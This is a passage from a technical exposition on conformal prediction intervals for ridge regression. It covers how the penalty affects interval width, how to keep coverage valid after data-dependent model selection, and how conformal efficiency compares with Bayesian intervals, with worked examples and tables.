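In the formula 2z√(σ² + N²), the confidence level affects only z and the penalty affects only N². The penalty that gives the narrowest 90% interval therefore also gives the narrowest 50% and 99% intervals. Its efficiency curve, the plot of mean width against confidence level, lies below the curves of all other penalties.

Gaussian noise is not necessary for this. It is enough that the noise has a symmetric density with a single peak at zero:

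1. The half-width of the interval is the smallest t for which P(|ξ + NZ| ≤ t) reaches 1 − ε.
2. Hold Z fixed. The event |ξ + NZ| ≤ t means that ξ lies in an interval of length 2t centred at −NZ.
3. The probability of such an interval is greatest when its centre is at zero, and it falls, or at least does not rise, as the centre moves away. This follows from the shape of the density, because a small shift swaps a strip of the interval at one end for a strip farther from the peak at the other.
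4. A larger N moves the centre farther from zero for every value of Z. Averaging over Z, P(|ξ + NZ| ≤ t) cannot rise when N does, whatever t is.
5. So a larger N never gives a narrower interval at any level.

The argument allows heavy-tailed noise, provided that the noise variance is finite. It also covers inputs of different scales if the interval has the same width at every input, as in split conformal prediction, because one can hold ρ fixed along with Z. In full conformal prediction with inputs of different scales, the factor 1 + g varies between observations and changes with the penalty, so the width depends on more than N.

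Under these conditions, the penalty that minimises the mean squared error of the predictions also minimises the interval width at every confidence level. One can therefore tune the penalty for point prediction without considering the confidence level.

### When the best penalty depends on the level

Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, point out that a more accurate predictor can have wider intervals. In their example, the noise is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so its distribution is symmetric but has two peaks. If the coefficients are known exactly, every label lies 1 away from its prediction, so an interval centred on the prediction must be 2 wide to contain any labels, even at the 40% level. If the coefficients are slightly wrong, some labels fall closer to the prediction, and a narrower interval is enough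 at that level.

This can change which penalty gives the narrower interval. With d/n = 0.5, signal variance 1 and this noise, N² is the same as in the earlier table, because it depends on the noise only through its variance. At the 90% level, the interval is 3.65 wide with the best penalty and 4.57 wide with almost none. At the 40% level, the widths are 1.68 and 1.66, so the less accurate predictor, with almost no penalty, gives a slightly narrower interval.

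Skewed noise can have a similar effect. Suppose the noise is an exponential variable with mean 1, shifted down by 1, so it has mean zero and a long right tail. The density peaks at −1, so an interval centred on the prediction is badly placed to take advantage of the peak. A moderate estimation error moves some of the probability from the peak towards the centre.

| Confidence level | Width, N = 0 | Width, N = 0.5 |
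|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 2.61 | 3.29 |

The less accurate predictor gives narrower intervals only at confidence levels up to about 35%, and by a few per cent at most, so this would rarely change anyone's decision.

Whether a smaller estimation error gives a narrower interval also depends on the nonconformity measure. The intervals of Steinberger and Leeb leave out equal shares of the leave-one-out residuals at each end. In the limit with equal scales, they are the same as the intervals from signed residuals, because r(1 + g) is then approximately the leave-one-out residual. Steinberger and Leeb show that a smaller estimation error never widens these intervals if the noise density is log-concave, as it is for Gaussian, uniform and exponential noise. So with exponential noise, the ranking of penalties can depend on the level for absolute residuals but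 not for signed ones. The condition excludes heavy-tailed noise such as Student's t, but the argument about absolute residuals still works there.

A wrong model can cause larger reversals, and at commonly used levels. Suppose 95% of the inputs are −1 or 1, in equal numbers, and their labels equal the input. The other 5% are −5 or 5, and their labels are 0 because the effect disappears at extreme values. There is no noise, and the sample is large. Without a penalty, the best linear slope is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 25) = 0.43, which gives errors of 0.57 on the ordinary labels and 2.16 on the extreme ones. With λ = 2.2, the slope is halved and the errors are 0.78 and 1.08.

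| Penalty λ | Slope | Mean squared error | 90% width | 99% width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 4.32 |
| 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.57 | 2.16 |

A 90% interval can miss all the extreme inputs, so the line only needs to fit the ordinary ones, and any penalty makes the interval wider. A 99% interval must also cover most of the extreme inputs, and the flatter line produced by a penalty makes it much narrower. The narrowest 99% interval has a width of 1.67 and comes from λ = 3.5, which gives a slope of 1/6 and makes the errors on ordinary and extreme inputs equal in size. Mean squared error is lowest with no penalty, but the 99% interval is then more than twice as wide as necessary.

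In this example, the estimation error is no longer Gaussian. It has one size at ordinary inputs and another at extreme ones, and the penalty reduces one while increasing the other. In the limit studied by Gibbs and Candès, the penalty can only scale the whole distribution of estimation errors up or down. The two cases differ because the model here leaves out a feature of the data that is concentrated in a few observations. The same difference could arise in a correct linear model if a rare input had a large effect, since shrinking its coefficient would hurt only the few predictions that depend on it.

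When the mean squared error is a poor guide, one can instead estimate the quantile of the errors at the required level, without a separate test set. Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, prove that leave-one-out cross-validation consistently estimates the whole distribution of ridge regression's errors on new data when d grows in proportion to n, even with a penalty of zero. The quantiles of the estimated distribution give prediction intervals whose coverage, conditional on the training data, is exact in the limit. Computing these intervals for several penalties shows which penalty gives the narrowest interval at 90% and whether it also does so at 99%.

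## Choosing the penalty to make intervals narrow

Conformal intervals are valid for any ridge penalty fixed before seeing the data, but in practice people try many penalties and compare the results. Suppose someone fits ridge regression with 100 penalties, computes a 90% interval for each from the same calibration set, and keeps the penalty with the narrowest intervals. Each of the 100 intervals is valid on its own, but the selected one may not be, because the choice depended on the calibration points and not on the test point. The test point is therefore more likely than a calibration point to have an extreme score.

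An interval can be narrow because the predictions are good or because the calibration errors happened to be small. If several predictors are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, their interval widths differ only by luck, and the narrowest interval has the lowest coverage. With 99 calibration points and a 90% level, that coverage averages about 85% for the narrowest of ten intervals and about 81% for the narrowest of 100. A larger calibration set reduces this effect, and with 1,000 points the average for the narrowest of 100 is 87.5%.

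### Choices that keep the guarantee

The coverage proof still applies if the penalty comes from one of these sources:

- **A value fixed in advance.** If earlier studies suggest the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of a coefficient, that ratio is a sensible penalty.
- **The fitting part of a split.** Cross-validation inside the fitting part can compare any number of penalties, by squared error or by the width they would give. The calibration set sees only the finished rule.
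- **A symmetric rule that includes the test point.** In full conformal prediction, one can repeat the choice of penalty for every candidate label, using all n + 1 observations.

For ridge regression and leave-one-out cross-validation, the last option needs only about one fit per penalty. The leave-one-out error of an observation is its residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ = xᵢ'(X'X + xx' + aI)⁻¹xᵢ depends only on the inputs. The residuals are linear in the candidate label y, so the sum of squared leave-one-out errors is a parabola in y. Each of the K penalties gives one parabola, and the lowest one changes at most 2K − 2 times as y increases. Between changes the penalty is constant, so the sorting algorithm for a fixed penalty finds the labels to keep.

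### Taking the narrowest interval

Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*, ask how much coverage is lost by simply taking the narrowest interval. Their *efficiency-first* algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a fitting part and a calibration set of n observations.
2. Fit K models to the fitting part.
3. Compute the split conformal interval of each model from the calibration set.
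4. Return the narrowest.

Adding up the error rates gives a crude bound. If each interval misses 10% of the time, the winner misses at most K × 10% of the time, which is no guarantee at all once K reaches ten. For independent draws, Yang and Kuchibhotla prove that coverage is at least

(1 + 1/n)(1 − ε) − (√(log(2K)/2) + 1/3)/√n.

The proof bounds the difference between the share of calibration scores below a threshold and the probability that a new score falls below it. For one model, the chance that this difference exceeds s at any threshold is at most 2exp(−2ns²). For K models, this bound is K times larger, so the largest difference over all the models is typically no more than about √(log(2K)/(2n)). Each of the K intervals contains at least a share (1 + 1/n)(1 − ε) of the calibration labels, so the selected interval's coverage is below that share by at most the largest difference, whichever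 model is selected.

With 100 penalties and 1,000 calibration points, log(200) is 5.30, so the numerator is 1.63 + 0.33 = 1.96. Dividing by √1000 = 31.6 gives a loss of 0.062. Subtracting this loss from the first term, 0.901, lowers the guarantee at the 90% level to 83.9%.

| Calibration points | 10 penalties | 100 penalties | 1,000 penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.3% | 71.3% | 68.1% |
| 1,000 | 85.2% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
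| 10,000 | 88.5% | 88.0% | 87.7% |

The number of penalties, K, affects the bound much less than the number of calibration points does, because the bound depends on K only through the square root of its logarithm. The bound is somewhat conservative, since it guarantees 83.9% coverage where the predictors with unrelated errors had 87.5%. The same proof applies to splitting the data many times and keeping the split with the narrowest interval.

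Starting from a higher confidence level can restore a 90% guarantee. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, found that the resulting intervals are often extremely wide. For 100 penalties and 1,000 calibration points, the level has to be 96.1%, which makes the intervals 26% wider than at 90% if the errors are Gaussian. With fewer than 385 calibration points, the intervals are infinite.

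### Exact coverage after the choice

The *validity-first* algorithm of Yang and Kuchibhotla divides the data into three parts. It fits the K models to the first part, selects the one with the narrowest intervals on the second, and recomputes that model's interval from the third. Because the algorithm doesn't use the third part to select the model, coverage is at least 1 − ε for any exchangeable data.

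The algorithm no longer returns the narrowest interval, only one close to it. For intervals of the form ŷ ± q, the width exceeds the narrowest of the K intervals by at most

6L[(log(4K/δ)/m)^(γ/2) + (2/m)^γ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the size of the smaller of the second and third parts, and L and γ describe how fast the quantiles of the absolute error change near the 1 − ε quantile. Two quantiles at levels p and p′ may differ by at most L|p − p′|^γ.

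The bound is useful for showing how fast the excess width shrinks as the sample grows, rather than for its numerical value. For Gaussian errors, γ is 1 and L is about 5 at the 90% level. With 100 penalties and δ = 0.05, each of the two parts needs about 80,000 observations before the bound on the excess falls to a tenth of the interval's width. In smaller samples, the main drawback of the third part is that it leaves fewer observations for fitting and calibration.

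Liang and colleagues do without the third part of the data by applying full conformal prediction to the choice of model. Their method adds the test point with a candidate label to the calibration set, picks the model with the narrowest intervals on the enlarged set, and tests the label with that model. All n + 1 points play the same role in the choice, so coverage is exact.

Suppose two models predict drives of 40 and 42 minutes, and each model's interval extends on either side of its prediction by its k-th smallest calibration error. The (k − 1)-th and k-th smallest errors are 7.8 and 8.0 minutes for the first model, and 7.9 and 8.1 for the second. The first model's interval is narrower, so we choose it and get 32 to 48 minutes. Now suppose we add the new drive to the calibration set, with a candidate label of 49 minutes, before choosing the model. The label is 9 minutes from the first prediction,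 so the first model's k-th smallest error is still 8.0. It is 7 minutes from the second, so the second model's k-th smallest error falls to 7.9. We now choose the second model, and 49 stays in the interval because 7 is less than 7.9. Repeating this for every label gives an interval from 32 to 50 minutes.

The correction adds 2 minutes to the width here, which is the distance between the two predictions. Only models that are nearly tied for narrowest can be selected, whatever the label, so the correction adds little width when those models make similar predictions, as ridge regressions with neighbouring penalties do. Liang and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions on the models, the width approaches the narrowest available as the calibration set grows.

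### Ridge penalties, including negative ones

Yang and Kuchibhotla also apply their two algorithms to ridge regression with a continuous range of penalties. The bound with log(2K) gives no guarantee for infinitely many models, but because these models are linear with d coefficients, the efficiency-first version loses at most a constant times √(d/n) in coverage. This bound is pessimistic because it allows for any choice of the d coefficients, although only the penalty is chosen.

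Their range includes negative penalties, which enlarge the coefficients instead of shrinking them. The penalty per observation λ may go down to −κ times the smallest eigenvalue of X'X/n in the fitting part, for some κ below 1, so that the ridge objective still has a unique minimum. This was prompted by a 2020 finding by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues that the best penalty can be negative for data with many more features than observations, because the many weak features already act like a penalty. But when there are more features than observations, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, so the range allows no negative values.

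Yang and Kuchibhotla prove, under conditions on the tails of the data, that the width of the intervals from both algorithms approaches the width given by the best penalty for the true distribution if d/n goes to zero. They leave open the case in which d grows in proportion to n.

They simulated data from a linear and a nonlinear model, both with heavy-tailed inputs and heavy-tailed noise whose spread depended on two of the inputs. Each dataset had 200 observations and between 10 and 300 features. They tried 100 penalties between 0 and 200, and repeated each setting 100 times at the 90% level.

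The validity-first algorithm had coverage close to 90% throughout. The efficiency-first algorithm also stayed close to 90% with up to 100 features, and its lowest coverage at any dimension was 88%. Its intervals were 10% to 30% narrower than those of the validity-first algorithm, and 20% narrower on average. Some of that gain comes from undercoverage, and the rest comes mainly from splitting the data into two parts instead of three.

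Coverage of 88% is far above the guaranteed minimum of 71% for 100 penalties and 100 calibration points. Neighbouring penalties produce almost the same residuals, so luck has much less effect when choosing among 100 of them than among 100 unrelated models. When Yang and Kuchibhotla chose among 1,200 more varied sets, built from estimated quantiles, coverage on simulated data fell as low as 85% in small samples. On six real datasets, coverage stayed close to 90%, and the efficiency-first sets were 7% to 18% narrower.

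### Tuning on the training data in full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction uses every observation for both fitting and scoring, so it leaves no separate data for choosing a penalty. One can instead choose the penalty from the training data alone, then run full conformal ridge regression with that penalty, including the test point in the fit as usual. Gibbs and Candès prove that, when d grows in proportion to n, coverage conditional on the training set still approaches 1 − ε.

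The theorem requires that the choice of penalty not depend on the test point, including its input, and that the penalty per observation stay above some positive constant with probability approaching 1. The penalty does not have to converge as the sample grows. The data must follow the linear model of the previous section, and the noise must have eight finite moments.

The proof shows that the approximations for the residuals and their quantile hold simultaneously for all penalties above the constant. In a large sample, every such penalty therefore gives coverage close to 1 − ε for the given training set. This holds however the penalty is chosen from that range, including by ordinary cross-validation or by minimizing the width on the training inputs.

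As the previous section showed, leaving the test point out of the fit lowers coverage. Choosing the penalty without the test point does not have this effect, because the penalty acts on all the observations alike.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on the same kind of simulated data as before, with one feature for every four observations. They chose the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation from 201 values between 0 and 2, and compared the result with a fixed penalty of 0.1. Coverage approached 90% at about the same rate with both penalties. The candidate penalties included zero, which the theorem excludes, but an unpenalised fit is stable with so few features per observation.

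The theorem gives no bound on the error for a particular n, and it depends on the linear model. Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound holds for every sample size and any distribution, if the observations are independent draws. Someone with a few hundred observations and doubts about linearity can get an exact guarantee by repeating the cross-validation for each candidate label.

### A separate choice for each test input

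Choosing the narrowest interval separately at each test input is riskier. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*. With ten methods, one chosen at random at each input returns the empty set and the other nine return all possible labels. Each method has 90% coverage, but the narrowest set is always empty, so it never contains the true label.

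Their remedy is to choose at random and limit how strongly the widths can influence the choice. Suppose that each of the K intervals has at most a 2/K chance of being chosen, whatever the widths. The probability that the chosen interval misses is then at most the sum over the K intervals of 2/K times each interval's probability of missing, which is 2ε. Starting from 95% intervals therefore gives at least 90% coverage. The best rule under this limit picks at random from the narrower half of the intervals.

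The limit can be any multiple c/K of 1/K, and the error rate is then at most cε. The choice ignores the widths when c = 1 and always takes the narrowest interval when c = K. Taking the narrowest interval therefore requires each interval to have an error rate of ε/K to keep the overall rate at most ε. Hegazy and colleagues prove that, with suitable starting probabilities, no rule with the same stability has a smaller expected width than theirs.

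Razafindrakoto and colleagues object that this method guarantees coverage only at a level below 1 − ε and requires extra parameters. Starting from a higher confidence level restores the guarantee but widens the intervals. For Gaussian errors, 95% intervals are 19% wider than 90% intervals. In the earlier example with one feature for every two observations, a penalty five times too large or too small made the intervals only 6.5% wider. Choosing a penalty for each input is therefore rarely worthwhile. The method makes more sense for choosing among very different models that do well at different inputs.

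### Width or squared error as the target

Most people choose a ridge penalty by squared error. Razafindrakoto and colleagues (in January 2026) proposed choosing it by interval size instead, for kernel methods with a ridge penalty:

1. Divide the data into two parts.
2. For each penalty on a list, compute the prediction set of every observation in the first part from the other observations in that part. Choose the penalty with the smallest average set size, or the largest such penalty if several tie.
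3. Compute the prediction set for the test input from the second part, using the chosen penalty.

Coverage is at least 1 − ε because the second part of the data had no influence on the penalty, but the final fit uses only that part. In the example with one feature for every two observations, halving the data raises the width at the best penalty by 7%, from 3.91 to 4.18. A penalty that is wrong by a factor of five widens the intervals slightly less than that, so in this example a rough guess at the penalty and all the data would give slightly narrower intervals.

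Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, choose the predictor itself to make intervals narrow. They start by observing that calibration already minimises width for a given predictor f. The shortest interval of the form f(x) ± t with coverage 1 − ε has t equal to the 1 − ε quantile of the absolute error. Split conformal prediction finds the smallest t for which these intervals cover a share (1 − ε)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration labels, which is the same problem with a sample in place of the distribution.

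They call the amount by which an interval exceeds the shortest possible one its *excess volume*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the conformal interval is no wider than the ideal interval for the same predictor at the slightly higher level

1 − ε + (1 − ε)/n + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For a 90% interval with 1,000 calibration points and δ = 0.05, this level is 94.4%. If the errors are Gaussian, the conformal interval is at most 16% wider than the ideal one, or at most 4% wider with 10,000 points.

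However, calibration cannot make up for a badly chosen predictor. The predictor that gives the shortest intervals is the one with the smallest 1 − ε quantile of absolute error, whereas least squares minimises squared error. Le Bars and Humbert's method, *EffOrt*, trains the predictor to minimise this quantile on the fitting part of the data and then calibrates as usual, so coverage is exact. Because the quantile has no usable gradient, the method minimises a smooth approximation of it by gradient descent.

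Le Bars and Humbert's bound on the excess volume of EffOrt has one term for calibration and another for learning. For a choice among M predictors, the learning term is 4L(log(2M/δ)/(2n))^(γ/2), where n is now the size of the fitting part. With 100 predictors, fitting and calibration parts of equal size, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learning term is about three times the calibration term. They therefore recommend using more of the data for learning than for calibration.

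They compared EffOrt with split conformal prediction on a linear model with three inputs. Each of the 50 runs used 1,000 observations for fitting, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. With Gaussian noise, EffOrt, least squares and a regression robust to outliers gave similar widths at the 90% level. EffOrt's intervals were narrower with three kinds of skewed noise, including Pareto noise with shape 2 and scale 1.

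A large-sample calculation explains the difference. This Pareto noise is never below 1 and has a long right tail, so the shortest 90% interval runs from 1 to 3.16 and is 2.16 wide. An interval centred on the mean, which is 2, has to be 2.32 wide. The robust regression gives less weight to large errors, which moves the centre to about 1.67. An interval centred there still has to reach 3.16 to cover 90% of the noise, so it has to be 2.99 wide.

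Under the conditions of the previous section, which include noise with a symmetric density and a single peak at zero, the ridge penalty that minimizes squared error also minimizes interval width. Squared error is then the better criterion because it can be estimated more precisely. With n Gaussian errors on held-out data, the root mean squared error has a relative standard error of 0.71/√n, compared with 0.88/√n for the 90% quantile of the absolute errors and 1.33/√n for the 99% quantile.

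Width is the better criterion when the two targets disagree by more than this sampling noise, as they did at the 99% level in the earlier example where the linear model was wrong at extreme inputs.

Without modification, EffOrt's training step cannot choose the ridge penalty, because it measures errors on the data used for the fit, and those errors are usually smallest with the smallest penalty. Choosing a penalty by interval width requires errors on observations left out of the fit. For ridge regression, the leave-one-out formula gives all of these errors from one fit per penalty.

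## What conformal intervals cost when the model is right

A Bayesian with a correct model knows in advance that the noise is Gaussian and how large it is. The conformal method doesn't use this knowledge and relies on the residuals to estimate how far labels stray from predictions. If the model is right, conformal intervals should therefore be less efficient than Bayesian ones, even with the best penalty. Burnaev and Vovk calculated the loss of efficiency for ridge regression.

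### The gap between the two intervals

They compare the Bayesian interval ŷ ± zσ√(1 + g) with the conformal interval from signed residuals, because the version with absolute residuals is harder to analyse. They assume that

- the inputs are independent draws from one distribution,
- the matrix Σ = E(xx') exists and is invertible,
- the coefficients w are independent of the inputs,
- the labels are w·x plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ².

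The number of features d stays fixed while n grows. Multiply the gap between the two upper end points by √n. The theorem states that the result approaches a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance

V = (ε/2)(1 − ε/2)/f(zσ)² − σ²μ'Σ⁻¹μ,

where f is the density of the noise and μ is the mean input. The same holds for the lower end points. So the two intervals differ by an amount of order 1/√n.

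The assumptions don't mention the prior or the penalty, so the result holds for any fixed a, including a = 0, the least-squares case.

The quantity μ'Σ⁻¹μ always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if every feature has mean zero, and 1 if the model has an intercept, meaning a feature that always equals 1. With σ = 1 and mean-zero features, the theorem gives these standard deviations for one end point:

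| Confidence level | Standard deviation × √n | At n = 100 | At n = 1,000 | Full width of the true interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 2.56 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 3.29 |
| 95% | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 3.92 |
| 99% | 4.88 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 5.15 |

An intercept lowers 2.11 to 1.86 and 4.88 to 4.77.

The limit has mean zero, so the conformal end point falls inside the Bayesian one about as often as outside. At this order the conformal interval is therefore no wider on average, but its width varies more. The average excess width is of order 1/n. With a known regression line and 100 Gaussian errors, the signed 90% interval is on average about 2% wider than 3.29 standard deviations. With 1,000 errors, it is about 0.2% wider.

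Variation in the end points affects coverage for a given training set. If the upper end is 0.21 too low, the chance that a label lies above it rises from 5% to 7.6%. But these errors shrink as n grows, so under these assumptions and for large n, the conformal interval has approximately the right coverage conditionally on the training set and the test input, as the Bayesian interval does.

### Where the variance comes from

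The proof starts from the threshold formula for signed residuals, in which the upper end of the conformal interval is ŷ plus (1 + g) times the k-th smallest value of rᵢ/(1 + gᵢ). The Bayesian interval is also centred at ŷ, so ŷ cancels when one upper end is subtracted from the other.

1. **Leverage drops out.** If the inputs have finite second moments, the largest of the first n inputs grows more slowly than √n, while X'X grows in proportion to n. So g and all the gᵢ are small compared with 1/√n, and the gap is approximately zσ − r₍ₖ₎, where r₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest residual.
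2. **The residual quantile splits into two parts.** A residual is rᵢ = ξᵢ − xᵢ'(ŵ − w). A theorem about quantiles of residuals, which Raymond Carroll adapted in 1978 from a result by Bahadur, shows that r₍ₖ₎ differs from zσ by (1 − ε/2 − Fₙ(zσ))/f(zσ) − μ'(ŵ − w), up to smaller terms. Here Fₙ(zσ) is the share of noise terms below zσ.
3. **Each part has a simple variance.** The share Fₙ(zσ) is a proportion from n draws, which gives the first term of V. The shift μ'(ŵ − w) has variance σ²μ'Σ⁻¹μ/n.
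4. **The parts are correlated.** If the noise happens to run high in a sample, its upper quantile is high, but the fitted intercept also rises and takes the same amount off every residual. The covariance subtracts 2σ²μ'Σ⁻¹μ, so the second term of V ends up negative.

The shift moves both ends of the interval together, so it doesn't change the width. By the same argument, the width has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))/(f(zσ)√n). At the 90% level this is 2.91/√n, or 9% of the width with 100 observations.

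### Why high confidence costs more

With 1,000 observations and a 99% level, only about five residuals lie beyond each end of the interval, and the position of the end depends on where those few fall. A Gaussian formula calculates the end from σ, which can be estimated using every observation. Even when σ is estimated from the data, the end has a standard deviation of only about z/√(2n), which is 1.16/√n at 90% and 1.82/√n at 99%. The conformal standard deviations are 2.11/√n and 4.88/√n, so the ratio of conformal to Gaussian grows from 1.8 to 2.7.

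For small ε, the conformal standard deviation is approximately σ/√(nε ln(1/ε)). Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence multiplies it by 2.6, while the true interval becomes only 28% wider. The Gaussian formula is more precise only because it assumes the shape of the tail. If the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian, the formula's estimates there are precise but wrong.

### Where the theorem stops

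The theorem assumes a fixed number of features, a large sample and a correct model. If the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size, the conformal and Bayesian widths can differ no matter how large the sample is, as they did in the earlier example with one feature for every two observations. That difference is hardly a drawback of the conformal method, since the Bayesian interval was narrower only where its coverage fell below the target level.

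The signed 99% interval is infinite with fewer than 199 training observations, so the table's figure of 0.49 at n = 100 is only an extrapolation.

Classical intervals that estimate σ, like conformal intervals, need a minimum number of observations before they are finite. *On-line predictive linear regression* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2009) compares the two minimums. With K features and an intercept, the classical interval is first finite for observation K + 3, whatever the confidence level, whereas the conformal minimum depends only on the level.

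Vovk and colleagues generated 600 observations with 100 standard Gaussian features and unit noise. Ten coefficients were ±10 and the other 90 were ±1. The classical intervals were infinite up to the 102nd observation, while the conformal ones could be finite from the 20th at the 95% level, the 100th at 99% and the 200th at 99.5%. For the first 102 observations, the conformal method fitted only the ten important features, which does not affect its validity. These early intervals are wide because the 90 omitted features act as noise with a variance of 90. At 95%, an interval would have to be about 37 wide, compared with 3.92 if the coefficients were known. Soon after both methods began giving finite intervals, their widths were very similar.

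### Ridge regression with 490 features and 500 observations

Lei and colleagues simulated an easy case with 100 observations, ten features, a linear model and unit Gaussian noise. The classical 90% interval had a mean width of 3.48, compared with 3.53 for full conformal least squares (1.5% wider) and 3.84 for split conformal. The jackknife was narrowest at 3.40, but it covered 89.2%.

In the hard case there were 500 observations and 490 features. Three settings differed in how well they suited the classical assumptions:

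- **A:** a linear model with independent features and Gaussian noise.
- **B:** a non-linear model with noise from a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, whose variance is infinite.
- **C:** a linear model with correlated features and the same heavy-tailed noise, whose spread depends on the input.

All methods used ridge regression with the same penalty, which was nearly the best one for setting A. The entries are coverage and mean width over 50 repetitions at the 90% level:

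| Setting | Full conformal | Jackknife | Split conformal | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.3%, 3.35 | 90.0%, 3.33 | 90.7%, 3.38 | 100%, 23.8 |
| B | 90.5%, 5.95 | 90.3%, 5.78 | 89.5%, 5.89 | 99.9%, 69.3 |
| C | 90.6%, 15.5 | 90.0%, 14.7 | 90.2%, 15.0 | 99.8%, 250 |

In the last column, the classical interval is seven times as wide as the conformal one even in setting A, where the classical assumptions hold. This is probably due to the noise estimate rather than to an advantage of conformal prediction. The classical formula divides the sum of squared residuals by n − d, here 10, which is right for least squares because an unpenalised fit uses 490 degrees of freedom. A heavily penalised fit uses far fewer and leaves large residuals, so dividing by 10 instead of something near 500 inflates the width by a factor of about √50. Multiplying 3.35 by √50 gives 23.7, almost exactly the reported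 width. A Bayesian interval computed with the correct σ would not be inflated in this way.

Setting A also seems to have been easy for ridge regression. The mean squared test error was 1.009, and noise accounts for 1 of that, so estimating the coefficients added very little error. With nearly as many features as observations, this is possible only if the signal is so weak that shrinking it away loses little. The ten active coefficients were ±1, so if their features had unit variance, the signal variance would be 10 and the formula for the best penalty would give an interval width of about 6.3.

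Without a penalty, the classical interval in setting A was 24.2 wide and covered only 86.7%. Full conformal least squares gave a width of 8.05 with 90.3% coverage. That width looks too small, because an unpenalised fit with these dimensions has prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 7.4, so a 90% interval should be about 24 wide. Truncation probably explains the difference, because Lei and colleagues computed full conformal sets on a finite grid of trial labels, and a set cannot extend beyond its grid.

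In further simulations with 200 observations, they varied the estimator, from the lasso to random forests, and its tuning. They remark that interval lengths were highly correlated with test errors, while coverage stayed at almost exactly 90% for both good and bad estimators. The correlation can fail when the noise has heavy tails, because a few enormous errors dominate the mean squared error and a 90% interval need not cover them. In setting B, the split method's mean squared test error was 11.1 and the full method's was 6.4, yet the split intervals were slightly narrower.

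### Kernel ridge regression

The theorem covers only linear ridge regression. Burnaev and Nazarov used simulations to test whether its conclusion also holds for kernel ridge regression, in which the number of effective features is not fixed. They used a Gaussian kernel, which treats nearby inputs as similar, and between 25 and 1,600 training points. In one group of experiments, the true function was a random draw from the Gaussian process that the Bayesian version assumes, so the Bayesian model was correct. In another, it was a fixed function, such as a step. The noise variance was either 0.1 or one millionth, relative to the signal.

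When the model was right, the conformal bands closely followed the Bayesian ones. When the penalty was 0.1 but the data had almost no noise, the Bayesian bands were too wide, because their width depends on the assumed noise. Far from the training points, both bands settled at a constant width, unlike the intervals from linear ridge regression.

Bayesian intervals can miss too many labels when the model is wrong, as coverage tests with two-dimensional inputs and 1,500 training points showed. With the correct noise level and a kernel width estimated from the data, the 90% Bayesian intervals missed 9.0% to 9.4% of the labels. With one fixed kernel width, assuming far too little noise raised the miss rate to 19.2%, and assuming far too much lowered it to 1.0%. On a function that did not come from a Gaussian process, the miss rate reached 35% in the worst case. The conformal intervals' error rates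 stayed within about three percentage points of the target for every combination of kernel width, penalty and noise, at all four levels tested. Burnaev and Nazarov gave no proof for the kernel case and left it to future work.

### Bounds for a finite sample

For split conformal prediction, there are now bounds that hold at finite sample sizes and show the role of the confidence level. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression*, analyse a linear model fitted to n₁ observations and calibrated on m others. One of their two methods fits the conditional median and uses absolute residuals as scores. They bound the average absolute difference between the width of the interval and that of the true interval by a constant times

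1/√n₁ + 1/(ε²n₁) + 1/√m + exp(−ε²m).

The terms with n₁ come from fitting and the terms with m from calibration. The first term is the typical error of the fitted coefficients. The third is the sampling error of the calibration quantile, the same kind of fluctuation as the 2.91/√n above. To control the quantile, the proof requires the scores to have a well-behaved density around it, which holds once the fit is accurate compared with ε. The term 1/(ε²n₁) covers the chance that the fit is less accurate than that, and exp(−ε²m) covers the chance that the calibration quantile is far from its target.

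The bound assumes that the median is linear in the input, that inputs and labels are bounded, and that the density of the labels stays between two positive constants. For absolute residuals, it also assumes that the true interval is symmetric around the median and equally wide at every input.

With n₁ = m = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the four terms are 0.032, 0.1, 0.032 and almost zero. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 10, which makes the bound useless. The second term falls below the first only when n₁ exceeds 1/ε⁴, which is 10,000 at the 90% level and 100 million at 99%. The excess-volume bound of Le Bars and Humbert has no corresponding term because it treats ε as a constant.

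Yao and colleagues used simulations to check whether the dependence on ε is real or a by-product of the proof. They simulated their other method, which estimates the two ends of the interval separately, with 5,000 calibration points and between 200 and 20,000 fitting points. The width error fell roughly in proportion to 1/n₁ at small ε and to 1/√n₁ at larger ε, as the bound predicts. In the range where the second term should dominate, the error scaled as ε^−2.24, close to the predicted ε^−2.

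For absolute residuals and symmetric noise, the term 1/√n₁ is larger than necessary. Lei and colleagues proved that if the noise density is symmetric and decreases away from zero, an error in the prediction rule widens the ideal interval around it by an amount proportional to the rule's mean squared error, which for least squares is of order 1/n₁. The increase is this small because shifting an interval slightly off centre loses coverage at one end and gains almost as much at the other.

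### The price of splitting

Split conformal prediction pays for both parts of the data separately. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, expand the average width into the true width, a term for the fitting error and a term for the calibration quantile. For least squares with d Gaussian features and unit Gaussian noise, the mean squared fitting error is d/(n₁ − d − 1), and their expansion becomes

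mean width ≈ 2z + zd/(n₁ − d − 1) + c/m,

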